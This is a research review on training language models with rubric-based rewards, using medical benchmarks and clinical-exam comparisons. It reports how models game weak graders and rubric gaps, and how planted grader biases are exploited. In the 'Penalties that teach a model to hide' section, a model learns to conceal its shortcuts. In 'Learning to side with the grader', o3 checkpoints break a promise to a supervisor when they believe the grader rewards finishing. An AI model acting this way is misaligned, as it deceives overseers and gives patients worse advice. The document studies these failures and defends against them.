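Studies in schools and universities have found similar results. *Using rubrics for formative purposes* (Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 21 studies in which students who used rubrics outperformed control groups by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. The benefit varied widely, and teachers often introduced rubrics together with other changes. To find out why some attempts worked better, Jonsson and colleagues examined 15 of the stronger studies. In the more successful ones, teachers explained the criteria and how to use them, and students received feedback on their work or assessed it themselves, then revised it.

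Critics doubt that sharing rubrics helps students. According to Jonsson and colleagues, Royce Sadler argues that written criteria cannot convey what good work is, so students need to judge real examples instead. Harry Torrance worries that explicit criteria shift students' attention from learning to "criteria compliance". Jonsson and colleagues reply that such objections rest mainly on anecdotes and personal experience. McIlroy's experiment gives Torrance's worry some support, because the students who expected checklists did worse when examiners judged the performance as a whole. But those students received only an instruction, without the explanation, feedback and revision that accompanied the more successful rubrics.

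Jonsson and colleagues also recommend that rubrics for learning cover several similar tasks instead of one. A student who has learned how to take a history of chest pain can use that knowledge with the next patient, whereas a memorized list of answers for one station helps only if that station comes up again.

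## What happens when a model is trained on a rubric?

A model trained on a rubric may learn useful skills, but any mistakes in the rubric or the grading also shape what it learns.

### The training loop

Researchers usually train models on rubrics with a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, often 16. They differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
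2. The training grader, a second language model, marks each criterion as met or not met for each answer.
3. Software combines the verdicts into one number per answer, the reward.
4. The software compares each reward with the group's average, then adjusts the model to make above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely.

The developer usually also limits how far the model can move from its original behavior.

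Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined how this process can go wrong in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their reward gives points for avoiding errors, whereas HealthBench only subtracts points for making them:

reward = (points for positive criteria met + points for negative criteria avoided) ÷ (sum of all points, ignoring minus signs)

The chest-pain rubric has 28 points under this formula. The table shows what would happen if the model wrote the three responses from the original example. The last two columns assume that the grader wrongly marks criterion A as met in the second response.

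| Response | Reward | Compared with average | Reward after the mistake | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets A, B and D | 0.89 | +0.26 | 0.89 | +0.14 |
| Meets B, C and D | 0.64 | +0.01 | 1.00 | +0.25 |
| Meets B, C, D and E | 0.36 | −0.27 | 0.36 | −0.39 |

Even with correct grading, training makes the second response slightly more likely, although it never tells the person to call an ambulance. This is because a response only needs to score above its group's average, and this group includes a worse answer. With the grading mistake, training favors the second response more than any other.

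As with rankings of models, a grader that is equally strict with every answer does little harm, because it lowers each score and the group's average by the same amount. Mistakes that favor one kind of answer do more harm, because the model can learn to produce more answers of that kind.

### Rubrics as rewards

Written criteria were used in training before prompt-specific rubrics were. Shan and Shao describe Constitutional AI, a 2022 method that applies one fixed list of principles to every prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced rewards based on a separate rubric for each prompt. Other groups were working on similar checklist methods at the time.

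Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, separately on about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts. Few expert-written rubrics were available, so OpenAI models wrote the criteria from reference answers, averaging 7.5 per prompt. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, did the grading during training.

The best rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than a model trained with a grader that rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the gain was up to 7%. Both are relative gains, not percentage points. For the best model, the grader read the rubric and gave one overall rating from 1 to 10, which served as the reward. Adding up separate verdicts on each criterion worked slightly less well, and using the same generic criteria for every prompt did worse.

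A smaller experiment compared physicians' rubrics with model-written ones. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Basis of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
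| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Training on the physicians' rubrics worked no better than training on model-written rubrics based on good reference answers, even though physicians had also written the test's rubrics. The gap of about one percentage point could be due to chance. Without reference answers, the model-written rubrics were less useful.

However, GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the HealthBench tests, so a model that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would have scored higher on both. This is less of a concern for the multiple-choice results because each question has a known correct answer, but the gain there was much smaller.

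### Testing a weak and a strong training grader

Mahmoud and colleagues, who work at the same company as Gunjal, used different graders for training and for checking the results. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-following version of the same small model, on 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts. In each field, they used GPT-4o-mini as a weak training grader in one run and GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model, as a strong one in another. In each medical run, the model went through the prompts five times and wrote 16 answers to each prompt every time, for a total of about a million answers.

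A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the trained models' answers to new prompts. Training never used the panel's verdicts. The table shows how well each grader agreed with the panel's majority vote, and with human experts on a separate set of older answers. For panel members, the first two columns show agreement with the other two members.

| Grader | Agreement with panel, medicine | Agreement with panel, science | Macro F1 with medical experts | Macro F1 with science experts |
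|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 82.9% | 75.8% | 0.763 | 0.745 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92.1% | 92.1% | 0.802 | 0.801 |
| Panel members | 95.3–97.2% | 95.8–96.9% | 0.797–0.809 | 0.794–0.813 |

The strong grader matched the human experts about as well as the panel did, so the panel is useful as a second opinion but not as ground truth. The weak grader was only about 4 to 6 points behind on macro F1, so a developer who looked only at this comparison might reasonably have chosen the weak grader to save money.

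### How much new credit was undeserved?

A rising reward can reflect better answers, more grading mistakes or both. To tell these apart, Mahmoud and colleagues saved a copy of the model every 25 training steps and looked at criteria that the training grader marked as met for the latest copy but not for the one before it. They then calculated the exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

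Suppose the latest copy gains credit for the emergency call (10 points) and for naming possible causes (3 points). If all three panel models reject the credit for the emergency call, the exploitation rate is 10/13, or 77%. The table shows the rates on 300 test prompts in each field.

| Field | Weak training grader | Strong training grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
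| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, the panel unanimously rejected nearly two-thirds of the newly earned credit. Versions of the model with 14 and 32 billion parameters, instead of 7 billion, showed about the same increase, so the pattern is not limited to the smallest model. However, all three belong to the same older model family.

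The researchers call their figures lower bounds because a criterion counts as undeserved only when all three panel models reject it. This holds if the panel's unanimous rejections are correct, but the strong grader matched human experts' judgments as closely as the panel members did, so some of the 15–21% may be the panel's mistakes.

The exploitation rate can also rise without the model getting better at gaming the rubric. Once real improvements become rare, most new credits may come from chance changes in wording or grading, and those credits are more likely to be wrong. The change in answer quality during training is better evidence. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the medical models on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

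| Training step | Weak training grader | Strong training grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak grader, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain, while the training reward kept rising. A developer who watched only the reward would have had no reason to stop training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which also compares a training grader with a stronger one, points out that a constant difference in strictness cannot explain a gap between the two graders' scores that grows during training.

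The model trained with the weak grader still finished well above its starting score. However, Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version only once, and another run might have peaked at a different point.

### Learning what a rubric is likely to ask for

Grading every saved copy with three large models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a cheaper sign that training had stopped helping. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrank while the panel's scores were improving. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

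Before any rubric training, the panel gave the model 0.75 on medical prompts when the model could see the rubric and 0.25 when it could not. After training with the weak grader, the model's highest score without seeing the rubric was 0.38. The untrained model could therefore already write most of what the criteria required when shown them.

Much of the training may therefore have taught the model what a rubric would probably contain rather than new medical knowledge. That can be useful, because a good doctor also knows what to mention without being asked. But a model that sees the rubric can restate its criteria, so the 0.75 does not measure medical knowledge either.

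### Three kinds of grading mistake

The four runs produced 53,447 cases where the training grader gave new credit and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 explained each mistake, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three main types. The examples in the table are invented.

| Type of mistake | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | 36.0% | Says to call emergency services and not to drive | Only says to call emergency services |
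| Treating an implied point as stated | 34.6% | Explains why the person should not drive | Only says not to drive |
| Accepting something similar | 29.4% | Says that the pain could be a heart attack | Says that the pain could be related to stress on the heart |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both graders and changed little during training. The model seems to have produced more answers that triggered the same kinds of mistake, rather than answers that triggered new kinds.

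Some of the disputed credits may be reasonable, since a physician could accept a clearly implied point. GPT-5.4 was on the panel and also generated the explanations, so this analysis had no independent check on whether the panel was right.

### Planting a bias in the grader

Cause and effect are easier to establish when researchers know exactly what is wrong with the grader. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) created known biases by adding a bonus of 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a particular feature. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with one bonus at a time and recorded the model's rubric score without the bonus.

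In six of eight runs, the total reward kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. In the other two, the model did not learn to exploit the bonus, which was for blessings in the run on general instructions and for a fixed format in the run on HealthBench. The table shows the HealthBench results after training on medical prompts.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 42.8 |
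| Rubric reward without a bonus | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 44.4 |
| Bonus for blessings | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

The bonus for self-praise left the model worse than before training. The other two bonuses removed much of the benefit of training, but scores still ended slightly higher than they started.

Gaming became visible as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. Wang and colleagues found that it appeared earlier when the rewarded feature already tended to occur in good answers. Ordinary training then made the feature more common, which gave the model more chances to earn the bonus. A model might therefore exploit a subtle preference for something usually harmless, such as extra detail, more easily than a preference for something odd.

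The bonuses were deliberate and fairly large, so these results show how much damage a biased grader can do, but they don't measure how often real graders have such biases.

### When the rubric leaves something out

A grader can apply every criterion correctly and still reward the worse answer if the rubric does not cover what makes it worse. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this problem in the medical model trained with the strong grader. They asked the three panel models to choose between its answers and the original model's on 500 prompts, with and without the rubric.

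The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when grading with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when grading without it. Both methods produced a clear winner on 432 prompts, and on 304 of these the trained model won with the rubric but lost without it.

The panel also rated several qualities from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric. The table shows how the ratings changed with training. The last column covers the same model's answers to HealthBench prompts, which were not part of its training.

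| Quality | Change on the original medical prompts | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 | −0.24 |

On the original medical prompts, only completeness improved. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The result resembles McIlroy's experiment, in which students who expected to be graded with checklists did better on the checklists but worse on global ratings.

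Overall ratings fell in all four runs, and they fell further with the weak grader than with the strong one. In a comparison that used GPT-5.4 alone, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the falls were 1.65 and 0.31.

Even without a rubric, the panel had instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These standards are sensible for medical advice, but they penalize the kind of answer that training had produced. A panel with other instructions, or human physicians, might have favored the original model less often.

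### What happened on physicians' rubrics

The training rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection that language models generated automatically. The HealthBench results are therefore more informative about expert-written rubrics, but they show only how a model scores on those rubrics after training on others.

Judgments made with and without the rubric conflicted much less on HealthBench. Among 718 prompts with clear winners, the panel preferred the trained model on 68% when it used the physicians' rubrics, but preferred the original model on 57% when it didn't. The panel's preference switched from the trained model to the original when the rubric was removed on 33% of the prompts, compared with 70% of the RubricHub prompts.

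Even so, the model's official HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to 0.31, while its overall rating without a rubric fell slightly, from 4.64 to 4.41. A developer who saw only the benchmark score would conclude the model had improved by almost half. The panel's ratings suggest that its answers had become more complete but also longer and less accurate.

### Rewards for saying more

Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause may be what rubrics give points for. A response meets a presence criterion by including something, such as a symptom, a recommendation or a disclaimer, and an absence criterion by avoiding something, such as a false claim. The researchers had a language model classify 12,956 RubricHub criteria, then compared how many of each kind the original and trained models met.

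| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Absence | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The remaining 1.1% of the weight fit neither category. Multiplying each change by its share of the weight shows that presence criteria produced nearly all of the 13.5-point rise in the total score. HealthBench is better balanced, with 76.1% of its weight on presence criteria and 22.5% on absence criteria.

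The model improved most on the criteria for safety disclaimers. It met 25.6% of them before training and 60.4% after, but the panel's safety rating fell slightly. A response that tells the user to consult a doctor earns the point for a disclaimer even if the rest of its advice is unsafe.

A simple calculation shows why this balance encourages longer answers. Suppose an extra sentence has a probability p of meeting a presence criterion worth w points, and a probability q of making an error that costs v points. Then:

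expected change in points = p × w − q × v

In the chest-pain rubric, naming possible causes earns 3 points and a false medical claim (criterion E) loses 8. If a sentence has a 30% chance of earning the 3 points and a 10% chance of making a false claim, adding it raises the score by an average of 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 points. If the rubric has no criterion about false claims, the average gain is 0.9. The gain is also 0.9 if the answer already contains a false claim, because the grader can mark criterion E as met only once, so further false claims lose no more points.

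Presence criteria are much easier to write than absence criteria. A physician can list the facts that a good answer should contain but cannot list every false statement that a model might make. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing model-written criteria about errors from their rubrics left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. They suggest that these criteria may have been too vague or irrelevant, since predicting a model's likely mistakes often takes human expertise.

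Mahmoud and colleagues also followed individual prompts through training. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (correlation of 0.53), make more factual claims (0.44) and make more incorrect claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were incorrect was almost uncorrelated with the number of presence criteria met (−0.01). Longer answers therefore seem to have contained more errors mainly because they made more claims. A patient may still act on any one of those errors.

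These correlations do not prove that presence criteria caused the decline in quality, because many things change together during training and the researchers did not train a second model on a more balanced version of the same rubrics. The planted biases show that a model can learn to exploit a flaw in its reward, but not that this imbalance caused the decline.

### Penalties that teach a model to hide

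An absence criterion can also fail if a model can meet it by hiding the problem. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not mentioning them.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), this was a small training run that did not contribute to any production model. Terms related to cheating became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention increased from 11.2% to 36.4%.

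*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's comparison with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

Google's case did not test expert rubrics, but a rubric could create the same incentive. For example, it might deduct points whenever an answer admitted that the model had not checked a source. The model could avoid the deduction by checking the source or by leaving out the admission, and a grader that sees only the answer might not be able to tell which it did.

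### Learning to side with the grader

The examples so far involve particular flaws in a rubric or grader. A model might also learn a more general habit of working out what its grader rewards and doing that, even when its developers want something else. Because the grader usually rewards what the developers want, such a model would usually behave like one that follows their intentions.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated what the grader rewards from what the developer wants by changing what a model believed about each. They took copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They trained some copies further on invented documents stating that the grader rewarded finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and other copies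 on documents with these preferences reversed.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believed that the grader rewarded finishing | Believed that the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader changed the early model's behavior by 16 percentage points and the late model's by 78. The late model was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so an ordinary honesty test could have made the late model look better.

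The researchers found a similar trend in choices about coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, developers and an invented European law. When the conflict did not involve the grader, the results changed little. The trend was weaker on some coding tasks, and the researchers do not know why.

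Højmark and colleagues' evidence comes from coding and honesty tasks, and they did not test expert rubrics either. A model trained on medical rubrics might develop a weaker tendency to follow the grader, or none. If it did develop one, correcting a single criterion would change the model's predictions of what earns points, but not that tendency.

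## Which rubric designs are harder to game?

Mahmoud and colleagues found that a model can gain reward from a grader's mistakes and from gaps in the rubric. Most proposed fixes keep the same grader and change how the criteria combine into a score, which criteria count at each training step, or what the criteria say.

### Making a criterion compulsory

On the chest-pain prompt, the response that never tells the person to call emergency services still scores 0.50. A developer could give no credit unless a response meets criterion A. A milder option is to group the criteria and give a group's points only when the response satisfies everything in it. The grouped scores in the table use three groups: emergency advice (A and B, 15 points), accuracy (avoiding E, 8 points) and explanation (C and D, 5 points).

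| Response | Ordinary score | Grouped score | Score if A is compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets A, B and D | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Meets B, C and D | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Meets B, C, D and E | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0 |

Grouping barely changes the score of the response that meets B, C and D, because it still earns every point outside the emergency group. Scores also depend on which criteria are grouped together. If C were in the accuracy group, the best response would score only 0.61, because it leaves out the possible causes and so would also lose the points for avoiding errors.

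Making criterion A compulsory fixes the omission but creates other problems. The two responses without the emergency call both score 0, so the reward no longer reflects that a false claim makes an answer worse. If every answer to a prompt leaves out the call, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Grading mistakes also change the score more. If the grader wrongly marks criterion A as unmet in the best response, the score falls from 0.85 to 0, instead of to 0.35.

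### How clinical exams limit compensation

Some clinical exams have compulsory items. *Use of Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* describes a Nigerian course on inserting hormonal contraceptive devices, in which trainees had to perform every critical step correctly and at least 80% of the others. *Documenting clinical performance problems among medical students* describes an exam at Michigan State University in which students had to pass at least four of six cases. To pass a case, they had to show minimum competence separately in communication, history-taking and physical examination.

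A more common rule requires candidates to pass a minimum number of stations as well as reach the overall pass mark. Without it, a candidate could do very well at a few stations, fail most of the others and still pass. But Homer and Russell (2021), in *Conjunctive standards in OSCEs*, argue that the practice is "under-theorised" and rests on too little evidence. They suspect exam designers use it partly because they doubt their own exams. Checklists can miss how good a performance was overall, and designers rarely check whether the finished stations cover everything they planned to test. Requiring candidates to pass a minimum number of stations may reassure designers without fixing either problem.

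Homer and Russell also note that making one particular station compulsory is hard to justify, because a single station's result is unreliable. The same objection applies to a compulsory criterion in an AI rubric, since physicians often disagreed about whether a response met even HealthBench's consensus criteria.

Another weakness is that exams usually fix in advance the minimum number of stations a candidate must pass, regardless of how difficult the stations turn out to be. Homer and Russell proposed four ways to set it from the results instead. *Setting defensible minimum-stations-passed standards in OSCE-type assessments* (Homer, 2023) tested them on 442 sittings of PLAB2, the UK exam for doctors who trained abroad. The preferred method fits a line relating candidates' total scores to the number of stations they passed, and sets the minimum at the line's value for the pass mark. The number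 of stations passed was almost as reliable as the total score (0.73 against 0.76). About a quarter of failures were due only to the minimum-stations rule.

The exam adopted this method in January 2024. *A review of the dynamic setting of the stations-to-pass requirement* (Homer, 2026) compared 32,234 results with what they would have been under the old rule, which usually required passing 10 of 16 stations.

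| | Old fixed minimum | New adjustable minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 59.0% | 63.7% |
| Failed only because of the station rule | 10.6% | 5.9% |

Under the new rule, 1,522 candidates passed who would have failed under the old one, and seven failed who would have passed. The choice of minimum therefore matters a lot, but exam results alone cannot show whether those 1,522 doctors were ready to practice. In a surgical exam with 13 trainees, described in *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence*, also requiring trainees to pass half of the stations made no difference, and nine passed either way.

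### Training with grouped criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests whether grouping criteria makes a reward harder to game. When a reward adds up separate criteria, each one is worth a fixed number of points, however hard it is to meet. A reminder to drink water can earn as many points as a correct decision about whether someone needs urgent care, even though the model can already produce the reminder almost every time. Training therefore tends to raise the score through the easy criteria.

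Grouping changes what an improvement on one criterion is worth. If the model meets each criterion independently, then:

value of improving a criterion = (group's points ÷ total points) × chance of satisfying the rest of the group

When A and B are grouped, meeting the easy criterion raises the reward much only if the model usually meets the hard one. Suppose training makes the model 10 percentage points more likely to say not to drive. With separate criteria worth 28 points in total, the expected reward rises by 0.1 × 5/28, or about 0.018. With A and B grouped, it rises by 0.005 if the model includes the emergency call 10% of the time, and by 0.048 if it does so 90% of the time.

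The paper's method, ProRubric, starts with model-written rubrics of about 30 criteria. Another model sorts the criteria into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a paragraph. It also adds a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as presenting an emergency as non-urgent. The training grader then gives one verdict per group.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B three times with each reward. They measured coverage with HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria and appropriateness with its consensus criteria, which check, for example, whether a response states an emergency referral clearly. Physicians wrote both sets, and the training used neither.

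| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Separate criteria, added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, with more weight on critical ones | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, with half the maximum answer length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One overall score based on the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

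Adding up scores on separate criteria cut appropriateness by more than half while coverage rose. Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss. Tripling the weight of critical criteria did not help. Limiting length made the answers 42% shorter but did not help either.

One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The model trained on separate criteria wrote a 10,890-character reply that met neither of the two consensus criteria for that conversation, while the ProRubric model met both in 5,277 characters.

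However, models trained on any reward in the table scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness, partly because points still add up across groups. In the paper's example, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The group for recognizing the emergency has 59 of the 233 points, and the group for possible causes has 118. An answer that failed only the emergency group would still score 0.75.

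Requiring criteria to be met together probably isn't what helped either, because one overall score did as well as ProRubric, and so did a version that gave partial credit for each group. The results are better evidence against scoring each criterion separately and adding up the points. This fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that an overall rating based on a rubric worked slightly better than a sum of points.

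The best result came from a simpler method, fine-tuning the same model to imitate existing answers, each the highest-scoring of six on its rubric. The model's appropriateness score rose to 66.3, and its HealthBench score was about the same as ProRubric's. Choosing once among finished answers gives a model less opportunity to find a rubric's weaknesses than repeated optimization does, although the model may have improved simply because the answers were good. However, the fine-tuned model lost 5.7 percentage points on a multiple-choice medical test, while the ProRubric model's score barely changed.

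### Adding penalties or an overall criterion

Failure clauses are a form of added penalty. Removing most of them from ProRubric lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5, a drop no larger than the differences between training runs. A test before training showed more clearly what the clauses do. The researchers edited the model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measured how much the reward changed on a 100-point scale.

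| Edit | Separate criteria | Grouped, wording unchanged | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword the answer without changing its meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Grouping criteria removed most of the reward for mentioning things, and the failure clauses penalized an unnecessary test. But deleting the most important advice only slightly lowered any of the three rewards. With separate criteria, deleting that advice changed the reward no more than rewording the answer did.

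The researchers also added one general criterion to every rubric, covering whether the response answered the question, stayed in scope and suited the person asking. Coverage did not fall, and appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 with separate criteria, from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric, and from 36.7 to 44.1 with one overall score.

This is the largest improvement in the paper from a single added criterion, but the criterion requires nearly the same thing as the consensus criteria used in the test. It also seems to discourage long answers more than bad ones. The training grader marked it as not met for 54% of the untrained model's answers. Adding terms from the rubric to those answers raised this to 82%, while deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57%. A stronger model reviewed a sample of the "not met" verdicts on the original answers and considered about half unjustified.

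### Hiding some criteria during training

A model trained with the same rubric throughout can learn a shortcut that satisfies one criterion every time. *Rubric Dropout* tries to make these shortcuts less reliable by ignoring a random part of each rubric at every training step. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. An answer that is ahead because of a single criterion loses its lead whenever that criterion is ignored, while an answer that is better on many criteria usually stays ahead.

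The researchers used GPT-4o-mini as the training grader and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, grade the same test answers every 20 steps. They tracked the gap between the two:

gap = training grader's score − stronger grader's score

In ordinary training on medical prompts, an 8-billion-parameter model's score from the stronger grader peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training grader rose to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to as much as 44 percentage points. The table shows the average score from the stronger grader late in training (steps 400 to 600).

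| Model size and field | Nothing hidden | About 30% hidden | About 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Hiding criteria helped most in science. For the largest model, hiding about half of them reduced the average gap from 37.2 to 29.5 points in science, but only from 40.3 to 38.4 in medicine. Hiding 60% of the criteria in medicine made the score slightly lower than with ordinary training, probably because too little of each rubric was left.

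The medical gains are less certain. The researchers ran most settings only once, but they trained the 4-billion-parameter model twice on medical prompts with about half the criteria hidden. One run scored 26.2 and the other 23.1, compared with 23.2 for ordinary training. The 3.1-point difference between the two runs, which used the same settings, was larger than any medical gain in the table.

Hiding criteria also did more to slow the decline than to improve the best model. The largest medical model peaked at 31.2% with no criteria hidden and 31.5% with about half hidden. A developer who saved the best copy from ordinary training would lose almost nothing, but would need a stronger grader to find it, whereas hiding criteria needs no extra grading. A stronger grader such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per word as GPT-4o-mini, though a developer could limit its use to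 occasional checks.

Repeated criteria weaken the method. If a rubric states the same requirement twice and each criterion has a 50% chance of being hidden, both are hidden only 25% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and hides them together. It raised the stronger grader's score by 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout. The 2.8-point gain comes from the setting with two runs of each kind, and averaging both runs reduces it to about 0.9.

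Randomly hiding criteria is risky when one criterion matters much more than the rest. When a step hides only criterion A of the chest-pain rubric, the response that meets B, C and D scores 10/10, while the one that tells the person to call emergency services scores 7/10. The researchers suggest never hiding essential criteria but did not test this.

They did test a method that gives more weight to criteria on which a model's answers differ. It scored 27.0 in medicine, below the 28.2 for ordinary training. Heavier weights also failed in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Together, these results suggest that changing the weights is not enough to prevent gaming, even though it can change individual exam results.

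### Repairing a rubric before training

Neither grouping nor hiding criteria adds a requirement that the rubric's author forgot. RubricArmor, a method from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, looks for such gaps by attacking the rubric before training begins:

1. A model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but still fails the task, and describes what is wrong with it.
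2. A grader checks that the answer gets full marks. Another model, which does not see the rubric, checks that the flaw is real and serious.
3. A model revises the rubric to catch the flaw.
4. The grader checks that the flawed answer now loses points, and a reviewing model checks that the revision has kept the other valid criteria.

The process repeats for up to seven rounds but stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name, so the repaired version adds a check for the location. An attack on the chest-pain rubric might put the instruction to call emergency services at the end of a very long reply.

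Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of response pairs with known preferences. The repaired rubrics picked the better response 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% before repair and 74.0% for the best competing method. When the attacking model described possible flaws without writing an answer that contained them, accuracy was 71.7%. The number of criteria barely grew, so longer rubrics do not explain the gain.

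The researchers then trained three small models on 2,000 general prompts and tested them on HealthBench Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The table shows the average score across HealthBench's five kinds of quality.

| Model | No training | Unrepaired rubrics | Best competing method | Repaired rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.6 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9 | 29.6 | 30.8 | 32.2 |
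| Qwen3-4B | 35.3 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 37.9 |

The gains over the best competing method are small but consistent. They are only indirect evidence of less gaming, because the researchers did not measure how much undeserved credit the models earned during training. The method also needs several model calls for each rubric, though the developer pays for these only once.

### Adding criteria as the model changes

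An attacking model may not predict what the trained model will do. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) instead compares pairs of answers during training to find errors and useful features that the rubric misses, then adds criteria for them.

The paper gives the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer mentions only this, while another adds a correct but unnecessary fact about how the resulting compound behaves in acid. Both get full marks, so training doesn't favor the more focused answer. Comparing the two answers could produce a criterion about irrelevant detail.

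This approach can respond to problems that no one predicted, but only after the model starts to produce them. It also adds work throughout training, and rewards from different steps may not be comparable if the criteria have changed. Yang and colleagues describe their method as complementary, since a developer could repair a rubric first and update it later.

### Sparse rewards and less detail

Stricter scoring can leave a model with little to learn from during training. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* put all the criteria into one group, every answer received the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets of answers to a prompt. Coverage was 33.5, compared with 35.0 for two to five groups. Grouping can also discourage thoroughness where it is useful. On research questions that call for broad coverage, ProRubric scored 61.1, compared with 62.9 for separate criteria.

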